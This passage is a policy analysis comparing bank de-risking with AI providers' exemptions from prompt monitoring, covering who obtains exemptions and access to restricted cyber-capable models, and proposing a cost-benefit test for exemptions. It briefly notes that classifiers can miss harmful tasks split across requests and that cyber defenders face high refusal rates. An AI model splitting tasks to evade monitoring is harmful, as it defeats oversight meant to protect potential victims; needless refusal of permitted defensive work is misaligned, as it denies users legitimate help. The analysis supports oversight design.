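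The survey of banks along the US border with Mexico is useful because the banks themselves reported closing accounts. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018) describes the region as high-risk for money laundering, partly because of the volume of cash and payments crossing the border. Congress's auditors estimated that 80% of banks there had closed accounts because of the risk of breaking money-laundering rules. GAO's *Banking at the Border* (2018) lists small businesses that handle a lot of cash among the most common targets. An estimated 80% of banks limited or refused accounts for high-risk customers because those customers attracted more attention from regulators. Reg Report (2018) gives a margin of error of 11 percentage points for both estimates.

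These are percentages of banks, not of customers. A bank that closed one account out of 20,000 counts the same as one that closed 500. The auditors judged that some of the closures and limits served the purpose of the law. According to Banking and Finance Law Daily (2018), they were more worried about banks that denied accounts to money services businesses, which include remittance firms and currency exchanges.

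The bankers' stated reasons closely matched the formula above. Radical Compliance's *Report Flags ‘Derisking Risk’ in Banking Sector* (2018) quotes them as telling the auditors that such customers were "very high risk for the bank with very little reward". Several added that recent penalties had made them more conservative.

### Did the rules or the profits drive banks away?

The FATF's 2021 review concluded that concern about profit was the main cause of de-risking, though money-laundering rules could contribute. The FATF wrote the standards behind those rules, so it had an interest in this conclusion. But the US Treasury reached a similar one in *Treasury Department Announces 2023 De-Risking Strategy* (2023).

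The disagreement is partly about what "profitability" means. The law firm Davis Polk points out, in *Treasury Department publishes its first De-risking Strategy*, that the Treasury includes the cost of complying with anti-money-laundering rules when it considers profitability. The invented remittance firm is unprofitable because it brings in only £4,000 and costs £6,000 to check, so someone could correctly blame either the small revenue or the expensive checks.

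Consumer Finance Monitor's *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation* criticises the Treasury for saying too little about banks' fear of their examiners. If a customer turns out to be a criminal, an examiner can decide with hindsight that the bank should have known. Banks file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year for similar reasons, since no regulator has punished a bank for filing too many. This is a commentator's argument rather than a measurement, but it fits what the border bankers said.

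A survey cited by Rice and colleagues asked correspondent banks why they had ended relationships. About 40% cited a change of business strategy, and about a third said the relationships were no longer profitable, because of the required checks or for other economic reasons. About 22% cited compliance or reputation. These reasons overlap, since a bank that leaves a region because its compliance costs have doubled could truthfully give any of them.

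Correspondent banks withdrew faster after the BNP Paribas fine, which supports the view that enforcement mattered. In the CPMI's figures, Africa lost 1.5% of its correspondents in 2013, 3.2% in 2014 and 5.8% in 2016, while Northern America's losses rose from 0.6% to 2.4% over the same period. But banks had begun to withdraw before the fine and were still withdrawing eight years after it, which suggests a more lasting cause than one shock.

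Governments wanted some banks to lose their correspondent relationships. *Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network*, a recent study from the National Bureau of Economic Research, found that sanctions imposed between 2021 and 2025 cut the targeted banks' links to the networks for major currencies. Those losses resulted from sanctions rather than careless risk assessments. Some account closures also came too late. TD Bank, for example, took a long time to close suspicious accounts.

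The best reading of this evidence is that banks stopped serving customers who weren't profitable enough, and that rules and penalties lowered the profit. Telling a bank that its fears are exaggerated therefore won't help a customer it would still lose money on.

### Where the customers went

When a bank drops a risky customer, the bank's exposure to crime falls, but total crime may not, because the customer can take the money elsewhere.

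One alternative to a bank transfer is hawala, in which a broker takes cash in one country and asks a partner in another to pay the recipient, and the two settle their debts later. Many people use hawala for ordinary family payments, and some brokers are licensed, but investigators may find little to follow when a broker is unlicensed. The GAO notes that channels outside the banks are generally less transparent and so more open to money laundering and terrorist financing.

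Charities say they have made this switch. The Global NPO Coalition on FATF's *Submission for Phase II of the Unintended Consequences (UIC) Workstream* argued that de-risking undermines the FATF's own goals by pushing money into hand-carried cash and unlicensed hawala. The World Bank's article on charities also says that delays sometimes force them to use less traceable channels. The coalition was lobbying for a policy change, but a charity has little to gain by admitting that it carries cash into a war zone, so the claim that some do is believable. That doesn't establish how much money moves this way.

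Rice and colleagues looked for signs of the shift in national data. Most countries that lost correspondent banks received more remittances in 2018 than in 2012, so the money was still getting through. Some of it may have gone through informal brokers or cryptocurrency, but it could equally have gone through the remaining banks or licensed remittance firms, and the totals don't show which. More $100 bills also go to countries with a reputation for corruption, but people there may want dollars for many reasons unrelated to correspondent banks.

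The FATF says only that some transactions "may be more likely" to leave the regulated system. The theory is sound and the anecdotes are plausible, but nobody has reliably measured the effect.

There is firmer evidence that criminals move between banks, as those who switched to TD did. They brought a great deal of money, which gave them an advantage over an honest remittance firm. A small charity that loses its bank can't offer the next one nearly as much, so pressure to drop risky customers may keep out poor customers more reliably than criminals.

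### Statements from supervisors

In October 2014 the FATF said that banks should judge customers case by case rather than drop whole categories of them. It has repeated this since, and in its 2021 review it called de-risking contrary to the risk-based approach. Yet correspondent relationships fell in every region in every year from 2015 to 2022, though they might have fallen faster without the FATF's statements.

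Supervisors' behaviour may matter more to a bank than their advice. In 2018 the GAO found that US regulators had issued some guidance but had done little to find out how their own oversight affected banks' choices. It recommended a review focused on this question, and the banking regulators agreed.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank supervision in the EU, published its *Opinion of the European Banking Authority on ‘de-risking’* in 2022. According to A&O Shearman's *European Banking Authority Publishes Opinion on Detrimental Impact*, the EBA suggested that national regulators talk more to both the banks that drop customers and the people who lose service, and that they remind banks that a risky customer can have a basic product instead of none. A basic account reduces the harm a criminal can do, as Singapore's limited-purpose accounts do, but it also brings the bank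 less revenue.

In 2023 the FATF revised its standard on charities so that governments would apply measures only in proportion to the risk. In 2025 it made simplified checks easier to use and added a procedure for dealing with reports that a country's rules are harming charities. MONEYVAL's *Mitigating the unintended consequences of the FATF Standards* describes how that body, which assesses mostly European countries, handles such reports. Charities can use the procedure to complain about a government, but it doesn't require any bank to open an account.

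### Rights to an account

A 2014 EU directive does create such an obligation by giving consumers who live legally in the EU, including asylum seekers and people with no fixed address, a right to a basic payment account. A bank must still refuse if opening the account would break money-laundering law. It generally has to give its reasons in writing and explain how to challenge the decision.

This approach stops banks from refusing small customers for being unprofitable, without trying to make them profitable, and the appeal lets someone outside the bank correct a mistake. Its main weakness is that the EU right covers only consumers, so it doesn't help the remittance firms, charities and foreign banks that appear most often in the evidence on de-risking. France goes further and lets a business or association that has been unable to open an account ask the central bank to choose a bank that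 must provide one.

On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing US regulators to look for banks that had denied services because of a customer's politics, religion or lawful business. It also directed them to stop using "reputation risk", the danger that a customer might embarrass the bank, in their guidance and examinations. In October two of the main regulators proposed a rule to put this into effect. In December one of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, published preliminary findings that the nine largest national banks had restricted services to some lawful industries, or put them through extra review, between 2020 and 2023.

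The order may help a gun shop or an oil company that a bank found embarrassing. It does much less for a remittance firm whose fees don't cover the cost of the bank's checks, because the bank isn't refusing it for political or reputational reasons. Removing reputation risk gives examiners one less thing to criticise, but the bank still faces the penalties for laundering and the cost of the checks.

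### Making small customers cheaper or more valuable

Other remedies aim to reduce the cost that makes small customers unattractive to banks. Several banks can share one verified file on a customer instead of each building its own. Rice and colleagues credit India's electronic identity system with cutting the cost of taking on new customers. The BIS is testing a system called Mandala, which checks a cross-border payment against all the relevant rules once and gives every bank in the chain proof of the result. Smets says the project has tried this for sanctions and for controls on capital flows. Neither example shows that banks took back customers they had dropped.

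Governments can also pay to keep a service going. IPP Media's *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (2024) suggests government-backed trade finance for exporters whose banks have lost their correspondents, since firms may need years to rebuild their foreign contacts. Australia has worked to keep its banks in the Pacific, and the OECD's *Safeguarding financial access in the Pacific by engaging Australian banks* argues that a limited government guarantee can help at little cost to the aid budget. A guarantee moves part of the risk from the bank to taxpayers, who may reasonably accept it if a neighbouring country would otherwise be unable to receive payments.

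The World Bank is supporting a larger scheme to protect correspondent banking in seven Pacific countries, including Fiji, Samoa and Tonga. The scheme took effect in April 2025 and will run until 2030. The Pacific Islands Forum's *CBR Project 2025 Annual Report* (2026) still described the number of active correspondents as unsustainably low and a risk to the region's whole financial system.

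## Would exemptions concentrate access to advanced AI?

Banks dropped small customers partly because checking one costs nearly as much as checking a large one. AI exemptions have fixed costs too, but a small customer that can't get an exemption usually keeps its account. Any commercial customer can use Anthropic's Fable models on the default terms, which include 30 days of storage. A refusal therefore shuts out only organisations that can't accept those terms, such as a clinic whose contracts forbid outside storage of patient records. If only the large organisations in that position get exemptions, the small ones will have to use older models instead of the newest ones.

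### Fixed costs and sales teams

Anthropic doesn't charge for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its version of customer-held monitoring. Anthropic says customers who keep the records in their own cloud account pay the cloud company for storing, reading, writing and moving them. Those charges grow with use, so a small clinic would pay little. Staff costs don't shrink in the same way, because somebody still has to check the contract, set up the storage and encryption keys, and deal with the alerts.

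If that work costs $50,000 a year, it comes to 0.5% of a $10 million AI bill and 100% of a $50,000 one. A large company would probably need more staff than a clinic, but even if it spent ten times as much, that would be only 5% of its $10 million bill.

The provider also has to decide whether a customer spends enough to be worth vetting. If vetting cost $5,000 a year and the provider kept 20 cents of each dollar a customer spent (both figures are invented), only customers who spent at least $25,000 a year would cover the cost of their vetting. If the provider did the same $5,000 check only once every five years, the threshold would fall to $5,000 a year, but the provider would be slower to notice that a customer had become riskier.

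Sales channels also favour large customers. Anthropic says it or the customer's cloud provider will contact organisations eligible for its temporary exemption, though others can fill in a form. OpenAI sends applicants to its sales team. A company that spends millions has an account manager who can explain the options and follow up on an application, while a small firm may never learn the exemption exists.

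### Who helped to write the rules

Large customers had a say in the design of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic designed it with more than 100 customers, and a quarter of the Fortune 100 took part in the discussions. Anthropic names Comcast, KPMG, Mastercard, Salesforce and Visa among the companies involved. It also worked with the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Citi and Wells Fargo. According to one endorsement in the announcement, eight members of a group helped settle who holds the data, who holds the keys and when a person may look at the data.

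Anthropic had good reason to consult these companies, which had specific objections and enough expert staff to test a design. But the system they helped to produce is designed for customers with their own cloud storage and a security team. A four-lawyer firm might have asked for an independent reviewer, bound to secrecy, to handle its alerts, and the announcement includes no such option. Anthropic lists law, healthcare and the public sector among the industries it consulted, but doesn't say how many of the 100 customers were small.

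AI developers may have gained a similar advantage with the US government. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that large companies had read the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models, while the preview largely left out open-source developers. The framework concerns model review rather than customer privacy, but a company that sees draft rules early can shape them or prepare for them, and so can a bank that helps design an AI provider's monitoring.

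### Law firms and Microsoft's exemption

The most specific report of who obtained an exemption dates from 2024. At the time, Microsoft could keep prompts to its Azure OpenAI service for 30 days and let staff read them if they contained hateful, sexual or violent content or mentioned self-harm. Such material comes up routinely in criminal and family law.

Legal Dive, summarising an investigation by Legaltech News, reported that only "managed" customers could seek an exemption, which in practice meant big enterprise clients. Applicants had to answer questions about their size, industry and use of the service. Four legal software companies got exemptions: Relativity, NetDocuments, Clearbrief and Macro. Much of the legal industry either didn't know about the monitoring or had tried and failed to have it turned off. One lawyer complained that AI was "supposed to be the leveler that allows us to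 compete" with big law firms.

The report relies partly on unnamed sources. It also doesn't give the number of applications, so Microsoft might have refused a fifth of the applicants or nearly all of them. It may have refused some for reasons unrelated to size. But the rule favoured large customers, and Microsoft's current rule still does.

### Who got the restricted models in 2026

Providers' decisions about who may use restricted models are better documented publicly than their decisions about monitoring exemptions. Access to a restricted model often brings more monitoring. For example, Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reports that GPT-6 Cyber customers face extra identity and security requirements and additional monitoring for rule-breaking. These access decisions are therefore indirect evidence about exemptions, but they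 do show which customers the same companies trust first.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. The initial list of 12 companies included one bank, JPMorganChase, according to American Banker's *'Knock on wood'*. Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were reportedly trying the model too.

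Community banks worried that they would have to defend themselves against the model's abilities while large banks got early access to it, according to American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models*. Their trade association lobbied Glasswing's members and set up a task force of nearly 100 bankers from 39 states, according to Independent Banker's *ICBA ensures community bank perspective is represented in AI security discussions*. In June, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to help community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities obtain security tools, including frontier models. American Banker doesn't mention any requirement that AI companies give these institutions access.

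Banks also faced obstacles to access other than size. GARP, an association of risk managers, quotes the Federal Reserve's vice chair as saying that "banks of all sizes" had expressed concern about access to Mythos. At the end of May, the governor of the Bank of England said UK banks had still not settled their access.

EU institutions were further behind. ActuIA reported in *Claude Mythos* in the spring that, to its knowledge, none of them could use the model, although the Bank of England, the Federal Reserve and the US Treasury had received briefings. According to The Decoder, Daniel Privitera, founder of the Berlin AI non-profit KIRA, said that Europe had no plan for securing access to such models. ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program* lists the EU among the public authorities working with OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, on cyber testing and standards, along with bodies in Australia,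 Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. But working with OpenAI on tests doesn't necessarily mean that these authorities can use its best model for their own defence.

Anthropic widened Glasswing in June by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Selecting partners by how many people an attack could affect is sensible if places are scarce, and it gives more weight to an organisation's reach than to its revenue. A few volunteers who maintain a widely used piece of software could meet the standard, but a rural hospital with 40,000 patients could not. Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced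 tools. The roughly 200 partners it had admitted were at most 0.1% of that number.

Open-source maintainers often work unpaid on software that large companies depend on. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, the Linux Foundation, which was part of the programme, promised them access and warned against leaving the best tools to "the few with the cash and the headcount". O'Shei (2026) raised a similar worry in November in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, arguing that vetting protects companies that can afford compliance, while independent maintainers face automated bug-hunting without the same help. This is one programmer's opinion, and Anthropic has said it will give maintainers of critical software priority.

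OpenAI at first admitted far more people. In April it expanded its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, a forerunner of the Daybreak tiers, to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individuals could apply through ChatGPT and companies through sales, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4 Cyber*. OpenAI used automated identity checks from the start, so vetting a small applicant need not be expensive. But it controlled its stronger models more tightly. GPT-6 Cyber went first to a limited number of customers in Daybreak Red, which is open only to organisations.

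People without exemptions are at a disadvantage even if they can still use the ordinary models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models.

Independent researchers may also get access on worse terms. Johnson describes a notice in which OpenAI told members of Daybreak Blue, the tier open to individuals, that it would use data from their personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had chosen not to share it. After members complained, OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, said that they could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. The complaints evidently had some effect, but a researcher working alone has no account team to negotiate privacy terms beforehand.

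The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* (2026) reports that 72% of the independent AI researchers it surveyed named developers' lack of transparency as a major barrier. This is weak evidence about who passes vetting, because the coalition surveyed its own members and transparency is broader than access to restricted models.

### Exclusion by country or ownership

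Some companies can't become customers. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies controlled from places where it doesn't offer its models, such as China, wherever those companies operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says this includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in those places. The ban could affect companies including ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

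Anthropic argued that authoritarian countries can legally force companies to share data or help intelligence services, even if their staff don't want to. It also said Chinese companies were avoiding its existing ban by using foreign subsidiaries, and might use its models to train their own.

The ownership rule looks partly like de-risking as the FATF defines it, because Anthropic doesn't assess the particular customer. A furniture exporter in Singapore with a 51% Chinese shareholder loses access just as a Tencent subsidiary does, and Anthropic doesn't need to find out how the exporter uses Claude.

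Anthropic's motive looks different from a bank's, though, because the subsidiaries of large technology companies would probably have been profitable customers. Individual assessment would also achieve less here than in banking because, if Anthropic is right about the law, an honest manager in Singapore could still be unable to refuse an order passed down through the parent company. Anthropic's later accusations against MiniMax suggest that its fear of evasion was reasonable.

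The rule is therefore best described as a security judgement about a whole category of companies, not about particular cases. The argument for applying it to a rival AI developer is much stronger than for applying it to a furniture exporter. Anthropic could distinguish them by considering what a company does as well as who owns it, but that would take more work, and a shell company like MiniMax's could have lied about its business.

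Governments can also exclude customers. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend access on national security grounds. Poireault (2026) reported in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* that the order in effect barred everyone except US nationals, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from the public altogether.

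Some members of Glasswing kept access to the older Mythos Preview throughout, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. The government had cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 "trusted" American organisations by 27 June, The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026) reported. The public got Fable 5 back only on 1 July, with more safeguards, according to Crosman's *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger* (2026).

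When the government restricted access, some organisations that Anthropic had already vetted lost less access than the public did, and American ones that the government trusted got it back sooner. This shows an advantage of being on an approved list, although it wasn't de-risking, because Anthropic was obeying an order.

### How exemptions can widen access

Refusing all exemptions could be worse for organisations with the strictest duties, such as the regulated firms that Willing described. If Anthropic had never relaxed its storage requirement, an advertising agency could have used the newest model but a cancer hospital could not have.

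Exemptions can widen access to a model while making it more unequal. Suppose 100 large law firms and 900 small ones can't use a model unless its provider exempts them from data storage. If the provider exempts 90 large firms and 90 small ones, 180 firms gain access. Half of those are large, though large firms make up only a tenth of the total.

The 810 small firms without an exemption have the same tools as before, but they may lose clients if a large competitor can now review a contract in an hour instead of a day. How much this matters depends on how much better the newest model is than the older ones that small firms can still use without storage.

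Small firms may not need their own exemption if they can buy software from a company that has one. If a vendor spends $50,000 a year on storage, contracts and alerts and spreads the cost over 500 law firms, it adds $100 a year to each firm's bill. The four legal software companies that got Microsoft's exemption could in principle have offered small firms the confidentiality that Microsoft would not give them directly. Anthropic already lets some products pass its temporary exemption on to "eligible" business customers, and says it is working to support more of them.

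This is the best answer to the concentration problem, but it has limits. The small firm must trust another company with its files and accept that company's prices and features. It is also unclear whether a four-lawyer firm would count as "eligible." And the vendor raises the same problem as the imaginary reseller, because the provider doesn't know who the vendor's users are.

People can also benefit from a restricted model without using it. Anthropic says that Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious security flaws in about the first two months. OpenAI's GPT-6 models found at least 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and built working attacks for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, according to Johnson, and the owners of the software have patched them all. A community bank that runs Linux gets the Linux patches without being vetted, though it still has to install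 them. It gets no such help with software that only it uses.

Competition limits any one provider's control over access. Anthropic, for example, announced its temporary exemption two weeks after OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR). Restricted abilities also spread to other models. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reported in August that cheaper models had improved sharply.

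Competition helps small customers less if every provider turns them away for the same reason. Suppose each of three providers rejects 70% of small applicants. All three would reject about 34% of applicants if their decisions were independent (0.7^3), but 70% if they used the same test of size. Having a Microsoft account team, a Google master agreement or access to OpenAI's sales channel are different tests, but a firm that fails one is likely to do badly on the others. Providers also have more reason to compete for a bank that spends $10 million than for a clinic.

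Customers can avoid provider monitoring without an exemption by using open-weight models. Developers publish these trained models, so a hospital can run one on its own computers without sending prompts to a provider. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reports that the Business Software Alliance sees benefits from open-weight models in every sector, including lower costs. The alliance represents software companies, which gain from cheap models, but the privacy advantage is real regardless of that interest.

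Running an open-weight model requires hardware and someone who understands it, which is a fixed cost for a small clinic. The clinic could rent space on another company's machines, but would then have to ask what data that company stores. The model also has to be good enough for the job. Being refused an exemption is only an inconvenience if the open-weight model is slightly worse than the best restricted model, but if it is much worse, the firm loses capabilities that its larger competitors may have.

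### What figures would settle the question

None of the main providers' published terms gives the number of customers who apply for exemptions or the number approved. Exemptions probably favour large customers, given the size tests and the 2024 report, but neither source shows by how much. To find out, an outsider would need each provider's approvals, refusals and waiting times, broken down by customers' size, sector and country.

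Approval rates alone would be misleading because they leave out customers that needed an exemption but never applied. If a provider approved 90% of large applicants and 60% of small ones, but 80% of the large organisations that needed an exemption applied and only 5% of the small ones did, then 72% of the large organisations that needed an exemption would get one, compared with 3% of the small ones. The provider would therefore have to estimate how many customers needed an exemption and didn't apply, perhaps by surveying those that use only its older models.

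Waiting times matter because models go out of date quickly. In the second half of 2026, new versions of Anthropic's Fable arrived every 10 to 12 weeks. A clinic that waited six months for approval would be two versions behind a bank that got its exemption immediately.

Small customers may protect their keys less well than large ones, so a gap between the two wouldn't prove that the provider was treating small customers unfairly. The fairest comparison would be between applicants with similar security and uses. If small ones still fared worse, the provider would have to explain why size mattered. Figures by country would need the same care, and a provider might have to group small countries together, because a single refusal in Samoa could reveal which bank was refused. The count of exempt customers should also include small firms that get an exemption through a software vendor, since leaving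 them out would make access look more concentrated than it is.

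## What conditions would make an exemption defensible?

Some hospitals and law firms can't use a provider's newest models if it refuses every exemption, but granting exemptions freely will shield some misusers from monitoring. For each customer, the provider can compare the benefit of an exemption with the harm that full monitoring would prevent.

### A cost-benefit test

Relaxing monitoring for a customer is worthwhile only if

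yearly benefit > p × (d1 − d0) × H.

- **p** is the chance that someone misuses the customer's account in a given year, after the provider has vetted the customer. It includes theft of the account as well as dishonesty by the customer or its staff.
- **d1** is the share of misuse that the provider detects with full monitoring.
- **d0** is the share it detects under the exemption.
- **H** is the harm that detection would prevent. If an attack would do $80 million of damage and the provider usually stops such attacks after the first $30 million, H is $50 million.

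The benefit is the exemption's yearly value to the customer and the people it serves, compared with their best alternative. A law firm that could do most of the same work with an older model gains only what the newer model adds. The customer's payments to the provider don't count as a benefit, because they only transfer money from one to the other.

The figures below are illustrative, not estimates.

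| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| d1 | 60% | 60% |
| d0 | 10% | 10% |
| H | $50 million | $5 billion |
| Yearly cost of exempting one customer | $50,000 | $5 million |

Suppose an exemption would save a hospital $150,000 a year on either model. The exemption easily passes the test on the weaker model, but on the stronger one its cost is 33 times the benefit. The hospital therefore merits an exemption only on the weaker model, even though its staff and security are the same in both cases.

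The test assumes that offering an exemption doesn't attract misusers. If it does, and p doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the expected harm from undetected misuse on the weaker model rises from $20,000 a year (0.1% × 40% × $50 million) to $90,000 (0.2% × 90% × $50 million). That is an increase of $70,000, whereas the test would give $50,000 even with p set at 0.2%. The harm to society may rise by less than $70,000, because some of the new misusers would otherwise have used a competitor's model.

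The customer and the provider get most of the benefit from an exemption, while strangers suffer most of the harm. A provider that counts only its own losses, such as lawsuits and bad publicity, will therefore set H too low and grant too many exemptions.

### Why the answer changes with the model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has shown how quickly a model's potential for harm can grow. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test in which three OpenAI models tried to break into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every run they completed, without human help. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, with a median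 time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. In April, the best result on an easier AISI network was Claude Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts.

Suppose a company upgrades from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra. Its vetting file doesn't change, but someone who steals its API key may now be able to break into networks that the older model couldn't have helped them breach.

The test doesn't measure H in dollars. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A thief using an exempt account would still face the safeguards, which have also improved. OpenAI reports that when it tested attempts to get round them, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, a provider that approved an exemption for the older model needs to reassess it for the newer one.

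Faster attacks also mean that slow monitoring prevents a smaller share of the harm from misuse, even as the total harm has gone up. If a break-in takes 15 hours and the provider needs three days to investigate an alert, the investigation may prevent the second attack but not the first.

H can also fall. A misuser who loses access to one model can switch to an open-weight model of similar ability, so detection prevents less harm once such a model exists. AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. It cautioned that this result doesn't show whether open models will also match recent jumps in ability.

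Anthropic already requires data retention only for models whose capabilities are a substantial step up and create elevated risk. It says these designations can change, but all six models designated since June 2026 were still on the list in early December, when Claude Fable 5 was six months old. If an open-weight model now matches Fable 5's capabilities, storing every Fable 5 prompt prevents less harm than it did in June, and exemptions for Fable 5 are easier to justify.

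### What nobody has measured

No provider publishes a figure for p, and a clean record among exempt customers would be weak evidence about it. Suppose a provider exempts 1,000 customers for a year and catches no misusers. If it could detect all misuse, it could be 95% confident that p was below about 0.3%. If it could detect only 10% of misuse, that upper bound would rise to about 3%, 15 times the figure in the example.

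The detection rates are also unpublished. Capability tests like AISI's measure part of H, but not how many attackers would try, what they would attack or how much damage they would do.

The benefit may be the easiest term to estimate, because customers sometimes pay for privacy. OpenAI charges 10% extra on newer models to keep a customer's data in a particular region. A company that spends $300,000 a year and accepts the surcharge must value regional storage at $30,000 a year or more. A similar charge for zero data retention (ZDR) would give a minimum value for the exemption, although a poor clinic might badly need confidentiality and be unable to pay.

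The estimated cost of an exemption varies widely across plausible inputs. With H fixed at $50 million, a p of 0.05% and a detection gap of 20 percentage points give a cost of $5,000 a year, while a p of 1% and a gap of 80 points give $400,000. A provider therefore shouldn't treat the result as a precise price. The test is more useful for comparing models and seeing which safeguards would reduce the cost.

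### Limiting what the exemption covers

Exempting a defined use, such as one tool for summarising patient records, involves fewer people and keys than exempting a whole organisation. If it cut p from 0.2% to 0.05%, the yearly cost on the weaker model would fall from $50,000 to $12,500. The customer has to build a restricted tool and sort its work into the right projects. The main objection is that staff may put other work through the exempt tool because it is more private or convenient. Restricting what the tool accepts would prevent much of this, so exempting a defined use is the better default.

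Real-time classifiers should stay on for every exempt customer, since they need no stored text. Their main drawback is that they interrupt work for customers whose ordinary questions look dangerous. The strongest objection is that they give false reassurance, because they can miss a harmful task split across several requests. That justifies adding other checks, but not removing the classifiers.

A ban on resale keeps a vetted customer from passing its exemption to strangers. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre named "illegal API resellers" as one source of the AI behind a recent rise in attacks. But a complete ban would also cut off small firms that rely on a software vendor's exemption. A better rule would let a vendor pass on its exemption if it identifies and monitors its users and accepts responsibility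 for what they do, although this would cost the vendor money.

### Checking after approval

Exemptions should expire, because vetting describes a customer only at one moment. Annual review has worked for the US exemption from cash reporting, but new AI models come out much more often than once a year, and vetting every customer again for each one would be expensive. The provider can avoid much of that cost by assessing H and p separately. H depends mainly on the model, so the provider can reassess it once for each release and apply the result to every customer. It can review p, which depends on the customer, once a year or after a change of ownership or a security breach.

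Customers may object that they can't build a hospital system around an exemption the provider might withdraw. Advance notice would help, as would a guarantee that the customer can keep using its current model during the review. Neither should apply if the provider finds signs of serious misuse.

Random sampling addresses mistakes in vetting. If a secret, random quarter of exempt customers were under full monitoring at any time, their average detection rate would rise from 10% to 22.5% (0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 10%). With sampling alone, the cost on the weaker model would fall from $50,000 to $37,500.

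The main objection to sampling is that it exposes the confidential material that the exemption was supposed to protect. Some customers would accept an independent reviewer with a legal duty of secrecy more readily than the provider's staff, though the reviewer would cost money and become a new target for thieves. Some regulated firms can't let any outsider read their files, and lawyers would need to know that the review didn't endanger privilege. For these customers, software could examine the sample and send questionable cases to a separate team inside the firm. That is less independent, so the provider should accept it only where the law or a professional duty rules out an outsider.

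Because an attack can take only hours, the provider also needs a way to stop an exempt account before a person has finished investigating. It could suspend the account automatically, but most alerts may be false, and an interruption could delay the work of a customer such as a hospital. An attacker could also trigger the suspension deliberately to disable the hospital's tool. The provider can limit the disruption by blocking one key or session, or by temporarily switching the customer to a weaker model. It should suspend the whole account only when several signs point to serious misuse, and a person should review that decision quickly.

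These measures reduce the cost of an exemption but may not make it acceptable on the strongest models. Combining a defined use with random sampling would lower the illustrative cost from $50,000 to about $9,400 on the weaker model, and from $5 million to about $940,000 on the stronger one. The hospital's $150,000 benefit would still be far less than the $940,000 cost on the stronger model.

### Treating small applicants fairly

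Published criteria, reasons for refusal and a right of appeal help honest customers find out what they need to change, and make it possible to correct mistakes. These measures don't reduce p or improve detection, and the provider has to pay staff to explain decisions and hear appeals.

Detailed reasons could also teach someone who intends misuse how to pass next time. A provider can tell a clinic that it refused the application because of weak key security without revealing how it detects false documents. It can withhold more detail when it suspects fraud. A different employee should hear the appeal, since the one who made the first decision has a reason to defend it.

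Shared vetting would make small customers cheaper to check. Suppose three providers each spend $5,000 vetting the same clinic. If a hospital association did one thorough check for $6,000 and all three accepted it, the total would fall from $15,000 to $6,000. A bar association could do the same for law firms. The providers would need to pay for the scheme or let applicants share the cost.

One bad decision by an association could wrongly exempt a customer from monitoring at every provider. The association may also be reluctant to reject its own members. Providers could reduce both risks by auditing a random sample of the association's decisions and remaining responsible for the exemptions they grant.

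### Proposals from researchers and companies

Researchers have often recommended bank-style customer checks for AI, usually together with more monitoring. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes that developers check the identity of people who want models with dangerous capabilities, and decide in advance which uses deserve access. It also suggests penalties for customers who evade monitoring or let unauthorised people use a registered account. The penalty for unauthorised use would give customers a reason to prevent an exempt account from being rented out.

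*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes giving verified cybersecurity researchers abilities that the model refuses to other users. In return, the researchers would have to prove their identity and accept more logging and monitoring. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) also requires logging for access to the most capable systems, along with identification and revocable access. It aims to make every use traceable to an accountable party. Full ZDR would defeat much of that aim, because a provider could identify the account but not reconstruct what its user asked for.

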